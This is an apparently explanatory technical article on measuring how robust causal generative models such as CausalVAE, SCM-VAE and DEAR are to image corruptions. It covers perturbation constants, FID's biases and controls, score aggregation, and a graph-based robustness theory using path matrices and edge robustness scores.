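Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the five severity levels with a continuous range, from the original image to the loss of all visible information. They collected human results for 14 corruptions and compared classifiers with people across the whole range. The comparison revealed weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed and a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had suggested. Some corruptions had similar effects on people, so a study that needs human data could test fewer corruptions.

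A similar study for Pendulum could ask people to mark the end of the shadow as the perturbation gets stronger. The top severity would be the highest strength at which their marks are about as accurate as on clean images. For CelebA(SMILE), people could judge whether the mouth is open. These limits depend on the variable, since blur may hide the shadow's length while the pendulum's angle is still obvious.

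*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) uses a finer scale, with 20 levels for each of its 12 corruptions. With the sixteen corruptions, three models and four interventions, moving from five levels to 20 would raise the number of comparisons per dataset from 960 to 3,840. A researcher could keep five levels for most corruptions and use the finer scale only where the score jumps between two levels.

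### Constants for small images

Hendrycks and Dietterich published separate versions of their benchmark for smaller images, including CIFAR-10-C and the 64-pixel Tiny ImageNet-C. YAMLE likewise has three sets of constants. The table shows some of these constants at severity 5.

| Corruption | 65 pixels or more | 64 pixels | 32 pixels or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
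| Defocus blur, radius in pixels | 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fog, amount of cloud | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Pixelation, share of the width kept | 25% | 50% | 65% |
| JPEG compression, quality | 7 | 25 | 40 |
| Brightness, amount added | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Contrast, share kept | 5% | 5% | 15% |

A 65-pixel image therefore gets more than three times the blur radius of a 64-pixel one. Pendulum's 96-pixel images are in the same group as full-sized photographs, although a 21-pixel-wide disk covers 22% of the width of a Pendulum image and 9% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph.

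For defocus blur, the severity 5 radii in all three sets are between 4% and 5% of the image's width, if the largest images are taken to be 224 pixels wide. Applying the same proportion to Pendulum means multiplying the large-image radii by 96/224. The next table shows how each choice affects a long shadow that is two pixels wide and starts 0.70 darker than its background. The values are calculated from the blur kernels, and the rescaled column leaves out rim smoothing.

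| Severity | Large-image radius | Difference left | Radius rescaled to 96 pixels | Difference left | 64-pixel radius | Difference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.29 | 1.3 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.23 | 1.7 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.15 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.09 | 4.3 | 0.21 | 3 | 0.29 |

The mildest blur setting for large images is identical to the strongest for 64-pixel images. At severity 5 on the large-image scale, a long shadow becomes a faint smear. A shadow only 10 pixels long nearly disappears, differing from its background by about 0.04, or 11 levels out of 255. If a model then draws the wrong shadow, the error doesn't show that it fails under slight defocus, because its input barely contained a shadow.

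YAMLE's fog and frost functions don't run at 96 pixels. If a researcher shrank the images to 64 pixels for those two and kept 96 for the rest, the same level number would refer to mild fog but severe blur.

The main text of the 2025 study by Benhamza and colleagues omits the constants, image size, random seeds and file format. Their 2026 paper also omits the constants and image size, even in its supplement. These settings could affect how the corruptions rank. In YAMLE, contrast and brightness are just as strong at 64 pixels as on larger images, but noise, blur, fog, frost, pixelation and JPEG compression are milder at most levels. If the 2025 study used similar constants, that may partly explain why contrast did the most damage on Pendulum and JPEG compression the least.

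### Building the dataset

1. **Resize** the clean images to the size the model takes, remove any transparency, and keep the result as the clean set.
2. **Scale** the colour values to run from 0 to 1, and do so only once. Most of YAMLE's functions already do this internally.
3. **Perturb** the images, using constants suited to their size.
4. **Clip** the values to between 0 and 1, multiply by 255 and round.
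5. **Save** the clean and perturbed sets in the same lossless format, such as PNG.
6. **Normalize** both sets when loading them, using the constants from the model's training.

Saving images in a lossless format avoids the slight compression damage that Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge in ImageNet-C's JPEG files. To test JPEG compression, the researcher compresses the image as a JPEG, reopens it and saves the result as a PNG, so that it undergoes JPEG compression only once.

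PNG files with transparency can cause problems because they have a fourth channel, which records each pixel's opacity. YAMLE's defocus function processes the first three channels and drops the fourth, while its Gaussian noise function adds noise to all four. Deleting the fourth channel can reveal the hidden colour of transparent pixels, which is often black. It is safer to paste the image onto its intended background before perturbing it. If the model needs four channels, the researcher can add a fully opaque one afterwards.

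### Random seeds and shared images

Every model and every intervention should receive the same perturbed files. Otherwise one model may get thicker fog over the shadow than another, and the scores will differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer their published files to corruptions computed in memory, so that evaluation is "deterministic and consistent", according to *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of their code's documentation. Saving every file is practical for Pendulum, where eighty versions of about 7,000 images make about 560,000 files, or roughly 15 GB before compression.

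Models that take different image sizes can't share the same files. The cleanest solution is to retrain them at one size, because otherwise a difference in their results may come partly from the resizing.

YAMLE's functions do not set a random seed, so the researcher has to. Computing a separate seed from each image's file name and the name of the corruption is better than setting one seed at the start of the program, which makes the result depend on the order in which the images are processed. If the severity is not part of the seed, Gaussian noise has the same pattern at every level and only grows stronger, which makes the levels easier to compare. Impulse noise needs a separate check because YAMLE generates it with the scikit-image library and doesn't pass that library a seed.

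Fixed seeds make a result repeatable but don't show how much it depends on the random draw. Repeating the evaluation on a second perturbed set, generated with different seeds, gives an indication of this. If the ranking of two models changes between the sets, the difference between them is too small to interpret.

### Errors and their symptoms

| Error | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
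| Perturbing before resizing | Halving the width averages four pixels into one, which halves independent noise | Models look too robust to noise |
| Scaling twice | White drops to 0.004 and noise swamps it, but contrast and defocus still work because they only take weighted averages | Noise is disastrous even at severity 1, while contrast and defocus look normal |
| Not clipping | A value of 1.1 becomes 280, which an 8-bit file may store as 24 | Black specks appear in white areas |
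| Saving only the perturbed set as JPEG | Every perturbation includes compression | Even an unperturbed copy gets a nonzero distance |
| Normalizing to between −1 and 1 before perturbing | Clipping to 0–1 turns everything darker than mid-grey into mid-grey | The score is already bad at severity 1, even for mild corruptions |
| Normalizing each image by its own average and spread | This largely undoes the contrast corruption | Contrast looks harmless |
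| Drawing new random patterns for each model | The models face different tests | Close rankings change when the test is repeated |
| Leaving transparency in | Some functions drop the fourth channel and others damage it | Some runs crash, and some noise scores are unexpectedly bad |

Running an unperturbed copy of the dataset through all the other steps reveals several of these errors. If the model's random draws are held fixed, the outputs for this copy should match the clean outputs exactly, giving an FID of zero. The researcher should also look at one image under all eighty settings, since black specks and grey shadows are easy to see in an image but hard to detect in an average.

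Widely used software has also had errors in how it produces perturbed images. According to its release notes, version 3.1.0 of TensorFlow's ImageNet-C fixed the order of cropping and resizing, and the file encoding. Scores computed with earlier and later versions may therefore not be comparable, even if both papers report "Gaussian noise, severity 3".

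## Scoring how much the output changes

After running the clean and perturbed images through a model, the researcher has two sets of output images and needs a number for how far apart they are. Counterfactual γ-robustness requires their similarity to be at least γ, so a higher γ is a stricter requirement. But Benhamza and colleagues measure it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which falls as the sets become more alike. Putting FID into the definition unchanged would label a model robust when its output had changed a lot. The inequality has to be reversed, with τ as the largest acceptable distance:

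$$\mathrm{FID}\big(G_{z_j=c}(X^*),\; G_{z_j=c}(X)\big) \le \tau$$

Benhamza and colleagues don't choose a threshold, so their results rank models and interventions but don't show that any of them is robust enough for a particular use.

### How FID works

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to compare generated images with real ones. The calculation passes every image through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and keeps the 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer instead of the predicted class. These numbers are the image's features. For each set of images, it then computes the mean $\mu$ of the features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance is

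$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu - \mu^* \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma + \Sigma^* - 2(\Sigma\Sigma^*)^{1/2}\big)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu - \mu^*)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma^*)^2$$

Suppose the feature has mean 3 and variance 4 on the clean outputs, and mean 5 and variance 9 on the perturbed ones. The standard deviations are 2 and 3, so the FID is (3 − 5)² + (2 − 3)² = 5. The FID squares the differences, so doubling both would raise it to 20.

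The FID formula treats the features as normally distributed, but real features often aren't. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* describes them as skewed, with several peaks. A feature that is −1 for half the images and 1 for the other half has mean 0 and variance 1, so its FID from a standard normal distribution is zero.

FID also doesn't depend on which output came from which input. Suppose a perturbation makes a model mistake lights on the left of Pendulum images for lights on the right, and vice versa. If the lights are spread evenly, the set of outputs under do(angle = 0) stays almost the same, so the FID is close to zero even though nearly every image is wrong.

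A per-image distance would catch this. In their 2026 paper, Benhamza and colleagues use such a distance for their theory. A model $F$ has an $(r, \epsilon)$-robustness margin $R$ around an image $x$ if

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < R \;\Longrightarrow\; P\big[\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x) \rVert_2 \le r\big] > \epsilon$$

In words, any perturbation smaller than $R$ leaves the output within distance $r$ of the clean output, with probability above ε. The researcher already has paired clean and perturbed outputs, so reporting an average per-image distance next to the FID takes almost no extra work.

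Small, local errors can be hard to detect, partly because the pooling layer averages each feature over the whole image (*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, 2026). Inception-v3 averages over an 8 by 8 grid. If a misplaced shadow changes a feature by 1 in a single cell, the average changes by 1/64. A change of 1 in every cell, perhaps from a slight tint, would change the average by 1 and contribute 4,096 times as much to the squared distance between the means. On Pendulum, a harmless tint could therefore affect the score more than a misplaced shadow.

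### Sample size and feature network

FID estimates from small samples are usually too high. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compares the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which should be almost equally distributed. With 10,000 images, the estimated FID was still about 8.1 and falling. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the size of this bias depends on the model, so using the same number of images for two models doesn't make the comparison fair. To a good approximation, the expected estimate from $N$ images is

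$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{k}{N}$$

where $k$ depends on the features of the images being compared.

Chong and Forsyth's remedy, which *ArtFID* (2022) also uses, is to compute FID at several sample sizes $N$, fit a straight line against $1/N$ and take its value at $1/N = 0$. If the FID is 12 with 5,000 images and 10 with 7,000, the line gives an estimate of 5 for an infinite sample. If the FID with 5,000 images were 12.5 instead, the estimate would drop to 3.75. Pendulum has only about 7,000 images, which makes reliable extrapolation difficult, so it is better to generate more with the dataset's program.

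The bias is smaller when both sets of outputs come from the same input images, as in the robustness test, because their sampling errors partly cancel. If the second set of images is an unperturbed copy of the first and the model's random draws are fixed, the errors cancel completely and the FID is zero at any sample size. As the perturbation gets stronger, the two sets of outputs have less in common, and more of the bias can return.

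The choice of feature network matters even more. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) split images of human tissue into two halves and measured the distance between them with six networks. The distances ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 for the same images, partly because the networks' features differ in scale. Multiplying every feature by 3 multiplies the distance by 9.

The 2025 study fine-tuned Inception-v3 separately on Pendulum and CelebA. This makes sense for Pendulum's drawings, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, but it means that an FID of 20 on Pendulum and an FID of 20 on CelebA(SMILE) come from different networks and don't represent equal changes. The scores also depend on the training task. A network fine-tuned to estimate shadow length would probably respond more to the shadow and less to grain than one trained to recognize objects. Reproducing the scores therefore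 requires the fine-tuned network.

### FID's own sensitivity to distortions

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by disturbing CelebA images in six ways, each at three strengths.

| Disturbance | Strengths tested |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 25%, 50% or 75% noise mixed into the image |
| Gaussian blur | standard deviation of 1, 2 or 4 |
| Five black rectangles | size set to 25%, 50% or 75% of the image size |
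| Swirl | strength 1, 2 or 4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10%, 20% or 30% of pixels turned black or white |
| Contamination | 25%, 50% or 75% of faces replaced by ImageNet images |

FID rose with every increase in strength. This supports using it to compare severities of the same disturbance but not different disturbances, because there is no basis for treating a 25% share of noise as equal in strength to a blur of width 1.

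Bhat and colleagues show how much such comparisons depend on the feature network. They applied 25 perturbations to 1,000 tissue images and rescaled each network's distances so that its least disruptive perturbation scored 0 and its most disruptive scored 1. The table gives results for four of the networks.

| Feature network | Salt-and-pepper noise | Blur | JPEG compression | 90-degree rotation |
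|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| CONCH | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Phikon-v2 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.74 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

Blur looks worse than JPEG compression with Inception-v3, but JPEG compression looks far worse with Phikon-v2. These comparisons use no generative model, so the differences come entirely from the networks. A thousand images is a small sample for this many features, but the gaps are large.

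FID can also rise sharply after changes that people barely notice. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, compared uncompressed photographs of faces with copies saved as JPEGs at quality 75. The FID between them was about 21, although they looked the same. Faces from StyleGAN2, a strong image generator at the time, scored about 3 against real ones. Compression had a larger effect on smaller images.

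Resizing alone can also change the score. When Parmar and colleagues shrank the same faces with two different software libraries, the FID between the results was 4.4. One library didn't smooth the images enough before discarding pixels, which left jagged edges. Pendulum's 96-pixel images have to be enlarged for Inception-v3, so this fault shouldn't arise, but both sets of outputs still need the same resizing function.

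The 2025 ranking will therefore make perturbations that FID is sensitive to look more damaging than others if a model reproduces some of the distortion in its output. Standard FID reacts strongly to JPEG compression, so compression's low score suggests that the models' decoders don't reproduce much of the damage, unless fine-tuning made the feature network insensitive to it.

A researcher can separate the model's response to a perturbation from the metric's by also computing the FID between the clean and perturbed *inputs* with the same feature network. *APEX* (2026) calls this kind of distance a "degradation signal" and uses it to test metrics. If the input FID is high and the output FID is low, the model mostly removes the perturbation's effect. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) shows which features account for a distance by splitting the distance into exact shares for different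 directions in feature space.

### Scaling by image area

To compare interventions fairly, Benhamza and colleagues scale each FID by the "spatial importance" of the intervened variable, meaning how much of the picture it accounts for. An intervention gives the variable the same value in the clean and perturbed outputs, so fixing a large object leaves less of the picture free to change than fixing a small one does.

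The main text doesn't give the scaling formula, and the ranking can depend on it. Suppose the raw FID is 30 under do(angle = 0) and 15 under do(length = 0). Suppose also that the pendulum covers 10% of the image and the shadow covers 4%.

| Score | do(angle = 0) | do(length = 0) | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw FID | 30 | 15 | length |
| Divided by area | 300 | 375 | angle |
| Multiplied by area | 3.0 | 0.6 | length |

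Both forms of scaling assume that FID changes in proportion to area, but the averaging in the pooling layer suggests that it grows faster. If the same error covers twice the area, the average features shift by about twice as much, and the squared distance between the means is about four times as large. Scaling also assumes that each variable has a definite area. That is reasonable for a shadow, but gender affects much of a face. Benhamza and colleagues have to break gender down into other attributes to estimate its area. Publishing the raw FIDs alongside the scaled ones would let readers check whether a conclusion depends on the scaling.

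### A model that ignores its input

A model that ignores its input gets a perfect FID of zero and can also pass a check of whether its interventions work. In *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) removed the encoder from a VAE trained on coloured handwritten digits. The decoder then received random latent variables and the requested digit and colour. When they asked for a different digit, a separate classifier recognized the requested digit in 97% of the outputs. But the outputs didn't keep the slant and thickness of the original handwriting, so they weren't counterfactuals of the input images.

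Even partly ignoring its input can make a model look robust when it reconstructs images poorly. If one model's features respond half as strongly as another's to every difference between images, its FID under a perturbation will be a quarter as large.

### Controls

Monteiro and colleagues use two measures that expose these failures when reported together. Let $f(x, p, p')$ be the model's output when the causal variables of image $x$ change from $p$ to $p'$.

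**Composition** tests whether the model leaves an image alone when nothing is supposed to change:

$$\text{composition} = d\big(x,\; f(x, p, p)\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between images, so lower is better. For a VAE, this measures how well it reconstructs clean images.

**Effectiveness** tests whether the intended change appears in the output:

$$\text{effectiveness}_k = d_k\big(\hat{P}_k(f(x, p, p')),\; p'_k\big)$$

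A program or trained network, $\hat{P}_k$, estimates variable $k$ from an image, and $d_k$ compares the estimate with the requested value. For categorical variables such as the digit, $d_k$ is accuracy, so higher values are better.

The next table combines Monteiro and colleagues' results for coloured digits with the robustness FID that each model's design implies.

| Model | Composition (lower is better) | Digit effectiveness | Robustness FID |
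|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its input | 0.00 | 10.5% | Same as the input FID |
| VAE without its encoder | 19.04 | 97.1% | Zero if the random draws are fixed |
| Complete VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% | Has to be measured |

The VAE without its encoder scores poorly on composition, and the copier on effectiveness. Real models often improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. On photographs of faces, Monteiro and colleagues made "smiling" interventions more effective by keeping less of the information from the input image. This raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.85 to 0.93, but it worsened composition, increasing the distance from 3.7 to 20.9.

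Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) use both measures in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*. For composition they add LPIPS, a perceptual distance, because they found pixel distance uninformative for detailed images such as faces. They also measure realism, using the FID between counterfactuals and real images, and minimality, which is whether the output changes more than the intervention requires. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports similar measures for CelebA. In these benchmarks, FID indicates image quality rather than robustness, so papers can use FID for two different comparisons.

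The networks that estimate the variables make mistakes too. When Monteiro and colleagues trained theirs on data in which colour depended on the digit, accuracy on digits fell from 99% to 91%, although the ranking of the models barely changed. For a robustness test, the researcher should use these networks to estimate all the variables, not only the one they set, in both the clean and the perturbed outputs. Under do(angle = 0), the angle will probably be right in both sets, and errors are more likely to appear in the light and the shadow.

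Another control shows what a given FID means. The researcher randomly splits the clean images into halves A and B, runs both through the counterfactual model and computes the FID between their outputs. Bhat and colleagues call this distance the floor, and they divide other distances by it:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{FID}(\text{clean A},\ \text{perturbed B})}{\mathrm{FID}(\text{clean A},\ \text{clean B})}$$

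A ratio near 1 means the perturbation had no detectable effect. The two sets in the numerator contain different images, because comparing A with its own perturbed copy could give a value below the floor.

Dividing by the floor cancels the overall scale of the features. It also removes much of the advantage of a model whose outputs barely vary, because its floor is low too. If a model always produces the same image, both distances are zero and the ratio is undefined, which makes the problem obvious. But ratios from different feature networks aren't fully comparable. When Bhat and colleagues compared tissue images from two sources, the six networks gave ratios between 7.3 and 17.4.

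### Combining eighty distances

Benhamza and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of each counterfactual model's eighty FIDs. The standard deviation measures how much the FID varies across perturbations, not how much the mean would change if someone retrained the model.

A plain mean gives most weight to the perturbations with the largest FIDs, which may be those that the metric is most sensitive to. In ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich deal with a similar problem by dividing by AlexNet's errors. If $\bar{E}_c(f)$ is classifier $f$'s average error rate over the five severities of corruption $c$, the corruption error is

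$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \bar{E}_c(f) \,/\, \bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet})$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the fifteen corruptions. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7%. It makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet under the brightness corruption and 89% as many under frosted glass blur.

A network can get a better mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. By that measure, robustness declined slightly from AlexNet to the ResNets.

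An equivalent for causal generative models could be

$$\mathrm{CD}_c^G = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \mathrm{FID}_{s,c}^{G}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \mathrm{FID}_{s,c}^{\text{baseline}}}$$

where CD stands for "corruption distance" and $s$ for the severity level. There is no clean error to subtract, because an unperturbed copy has an FID of zero. The baseline could be an ordinary VAE, but then everyone would need the same trained copy. The input FID is simpler because it requires no generative model, and it corrects for the metric's own sensitivity. In this invented example, each entry is a sum over the five severities.

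| | Contrast | JPEG compression | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input FID | 400 | 40 | |
| Model A, FID | 200 | 36 | 118 |
| Model B, FID | 240 | 12 | 126 |
| Model A, divided by input FID | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Model B, divided by input FID | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Model A has the lower average FID because it does slightly better under contrast, where the distances are large. After division, model B scores better because it removes most of the effect of JPEG compression, while model A removes almost none.

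Summing the FIDs across severity levels before dividing gives the most weight to the highest severities. Suppose the input FIDs at levels 1 to 5 are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150, and the output FIDs are 9, 16, 24, 32 and 45. The ratio of the sums is 0.42, but the average of the five separate ratios is 0.60, because the model removes little of the effect of mild damage. If the model will mostly encounter mild damage, the average of the separate ratios is more informative.

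Ratios become unstable when the baseline FID is close to zero, as it may be for the mildest levels. The choice of baseline can also change which model has the lower average ratio. A geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ ratios, avoids this dependence on the baseline because the baseline cancels when two models are compared. But a single FID of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so a model that ignores its input would still rank first unless the researcher also checks composition.

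## What the tests have found about causal generative models

Benhamza, Clausel and Tami's 2025 study compares interventions within three causal generative models, and their 2026 workshop paper compares causal models with ordinary ones. Both papers present their FIDs in charts and describe the findings as rankings, so the order of the models or interventions is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

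### Differences between interventions

Benhamza and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's robustness depends on which variable the intervention sets.

| | Pendulum | CelebA(SMILE) |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging perturbation | contrast | frost |
| Least damaging perturbation | JPEG compression | JPEG compression |
| Most robust interventions under noise | shadow position, shadow length | eyes open |
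| Least robust interventions under noise | pendulum angle, light position | gender, smile |

Under noise, models were more robust when the intervention set an effect, such as shadow length, than when it set a root cause (a variable with no parents in the graph). This held for all four types of noise and all three models. The evidence is weaker across the full set of sixteen perturbations, where models on Pendulum were generally least robust when the intervention set the pendulum's angle, a root cause.

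DEAR was more robust than CausalVAE and SCM-VAE. This result is hard to interpret because it is unclear how much of the input image DEAR uses.

### Causal models against ordinary ones

Benhamza and colleagues (2026) compared each model's reconstructions of clean images with its reconstructions of perturbed ones, and used no interventions. They paired CausalVAE and SCM-VAE with an ordinary VAE, and DEAR with BiGAN, an adversarially trained generator with an encoder. For faces, they used CelebA(BEARD), whose variables are age, gender, baldness and beard.

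| Dataset | VAE family | Adversarial family |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | VAE more robust than CausalVAE for most perturbations; SCM-VAE more robust than both | BiGAN more robust than DEAR for most perturbations |
| CelebA(BEARD) | Causal models more robust | DEAR more robust than BiGAN |

A causal graph therefore doesn't make a model more robust in general. The paper also doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because the causal models learn from labels and an ordinary VAE or BiGAN doesn't need them. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) suggests that labels alone can affect robustness. There, two VAEs that used additional information about the images withstood FGSM attacks better than a β-VAE, which had none, but they did relatively poorly when the information left out several important factors. A fairer test would compare CausalVAE with a VAE that receives the same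 labels but has no arrows between its variables.

Benhamza and colleagues also tested diffusion models, including CausalDiffAE, the causal model designed by Komanduri and colleagues, but deferred those results to a workshop that the paper doesn't name. It was probably *Causality in the Age of AI Scaling*, held in Tangier on 5 May 2026, because that was the only one of the three workshops listed by the AISTATS conference that dealt with causality. The organizers promised to put accepted papers on OpenReview, a public website for conference papers. No public copy of the diffusion results had turned up by October 2026, so it is unknown whether the mixed results extend to diffusion models.

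### How the graph can amplify an error

Benhamza and colleagues explain the differences between interventions by the structure of the graph. If the encoder misjudges the pendulum's angle, the SCM passes that error on to the shadow. The path matrix describes how errors spread in this way:

$$P = (I - A^\top)^{-1} = I + A^\top + (A^\top)^2 + \dots$$

$A$ is the table of arrow strengths. The first term keeps each variable's own noise, the second carries it along single arrows, the third along chains of two arrows, and so on. The sum ends because the graph has no loops.

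Pendulum has no chains of two arrows. If every arrow has strength 1 and the variables are in the order angle, light, shadow position and shadow length, the matrix is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An error of 1 in the angle's noise term produces an error of 1 in each of the angle, the shadow position and the shadow length, so the combined error has a Euclidean length of √3, or about 1.73. An error of 1 in the shadow length's noise term affects only the shadow length, so the combined error is 1.

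The largest singular value of $P$, written $\lambda_1(P)$, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a combination of errors. For this graph it is $1 + \sqrt{2}$, about 2.41. The combination that $P$ lengthens most has equal errors in angle and light, plus smaller errors in the two shadow variables.

Intervening on either shadow length or shadow position cuts both arrows into that variable, which lowers the largest singular value to about 1.93. The angle and the light have no incoming arrows, so intervening on them leaves the value at 2.41. By this measure, the two shadow interventions should be more robust, as the 2025 study found under noise.

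$\lambda_1(P)$, the largest singular value of $P$, is at least 1. If the variables are listed with causes before effects, $P$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is 1. The product of the singular values is the absolute value of the determinant, so they can't all be below 1. The largest equals 1 only if the graph has no arrows. In this theory, passing errors through the graph can therefore increase the worst-case error but never reduce it.

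### The edge robustness score

Benhamza and colleagues estimate how much each arrow contributes to $\lambda_1(P)$ with an edge robustness score (ERS). For an arrow $e$,

$$\mathrm{ERS}_e = \sum_{p \in P_e} w(s_p)\, y(t_p)\, \mathrm{Int}(p)$$

The sum runs over every path $p$ that includes the arrow. Each path starts at variable $s_p$ and ends at $t_p$, and its intensity, $\mathrm{Int}(p)$, is the product of the arrow strengths along it. The vector $w$ is the combination of errors that $P$ lengthens most, and $y$ is the direction of the resulting error, both scaled to length 1. An arrow scores highly if it carries a lot of the worst-case error.

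For the Pendulum graph with arrows of strength 1, $w$ is about 0.653 for both angle and light, and $y$ is about 0.653 for both shadow variables. Each arrow's score is therefore 0.653 × 0.653 × 1 = 0.427. Cutting the two arrows into shadow length should lower the largest singular value by the sum of their scores, 0.85, but the actual decrease is 0.48. The published numbers have the same kind of discrepancy.

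| Graph | Intervention | Decrease predicted by ERS | Actual decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, all strengths 1 | either shadow variable | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Pendulum, published | either shadow variable | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| CelebA(SMILE), published | mouth open | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CelebA(SMILE), published | eyes open | 1.06 | 0.72 |

The score never underestimates the decrease, but it can overestimate it. It is calculated using the combination of errors that was worst before the cut. If a different combination is worst after the cut, the score uses too low a value for the new maximum and so gives too large a decrease.

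The theorem behind the score requires the gap between the two largest singular values to be at least twice the size of the change to $P$. For the Pendulum graph with arrows of strength 1, the second-largest singular value is 1 and the gap is 1.41. Removing two entries of 1 from $P$ is a change of size √2, so the gap would have to be at least 2.83. The condition fails for this graph and also for the published Pendulum values.

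The score can still rank interventions correctly. Benhamza and colleagues simulated 300 random graphs for each of several sizes and densities, and compared the true singular values with the ERS approximations. The average correlations were between 0.93 and 0.99. The correlation can be high even if every predicted decrease is double the true one, so these simulations support using the score to rank interventions but not to estimate the size of the decrease. The simulations also tested only the approximation, not the robustness of trained models.

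The published Pendulum value for the complete graph, 1.71, may be a misprint for 1.77. All four arrows are supposed to have the same score. Equal strengths of 0.6 reproduce the published value after the cut, 1.51, and nearly reproduce the predicted decrease (0.45 instead of 0.46), but they give 1.77 for the complete graph. With 1.77, the actual decrease would be 0.26, still well below the prediction.

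### From the graph to a guaranteed margin

The theory turns $\lambda_1(P)$ into a statement about images. It builds on *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020), which derives how far an input can change before a VAE's output is likely to move by more than a distance $r$. A perturbation δ passes through three stages:

1. The encoder's average noise terms move by at most $b\lVert\delta\rVert$.
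2. The SCM lengthens that error by at most a factor that includes $\lambda_1(P)$.
3. The decoder lengthens the result by at most a factor $a$.

The constants $a$ and $b$ are Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input.

The encoder also draws its noise terms at random, so the theory has to allow for differences between two draws. If the encoder's standard deviations σ are the same for every image, Benhamza and colleagues show that the $(r, \epsilon)$-robustness margin $R$, where ε is the required probability, satisfies

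$$R \ge \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)\frac{r^2}{k^2} - 4\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}, \qquad k = a\,\gamma_f\,\gamma_h\,m\,\lambda_1(P)$$

The constants $\gamma_f$ and $\gamma_h$ belong to the SCM's functions $f$ and $h$, and $m$ belongs to the mask layer. If the expression under the root is negative, this formula gives no guarantee. A second formula, based on a different probability inequality, sometimes gives a larger margin.

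An ordinary VAE has no SCM, so its $k$ is $a$. The table shows the guaranteed margins for the invented constants $r = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\lVert\sigma\rVert = 0.3$ and $a = b = m = 1$.

| Model | $k$ | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 1 | 1.28 |
| Linear causal model, $\lambda_1(P) = 1.71$ | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| The same model after a shadow intervention | 1.51 | 0.72 |
| Nonlinear causal model with $\gamma_f = 0.5$ | 0.86 | 1.54 |

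Since $\lambda_1(P)$ is never below 1, only the other constants can give a causal model a better guarantee. SCM-VAE has no mask layer and leaves out $h$, so its $k$ is $a\,\gamma_f\,\lambda_1(P)$. With $\lambda_1(P) = 1.71$ and the same encoder and decoder constants as the VAE, SCM-VAE has a larger guaranteed margin if $\gamma_f$ is below about 0.58. Benhamza and colleagues attribute SCM-VAE's good results on Pendulum to this constant.

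A small $\gamma_f$ is not necessarily an advantage, because only the product of $\gamma_f$ and $a$ matters. Halving all of SCM-VAE's latent variables and making its decoder twice as steep would leave every output the same, but it would halve $\gamma_f$ and double $a$. A researcher would therefore have to measure both constants.

For CausalVAE, both γ constants are 1, so any help from the SCM would have to come from the mask layer. The published formula for $m$ counts only variables that have parents, but the pendulum's angle, a root cause, must also pass through the mask layer for the decoder to draw the pendulum correctly. If the layer passes root causes on unchanged, $m$ is at least 1, and CausalVAE always has a larger $k$ than a VAE with the same decoder constant.

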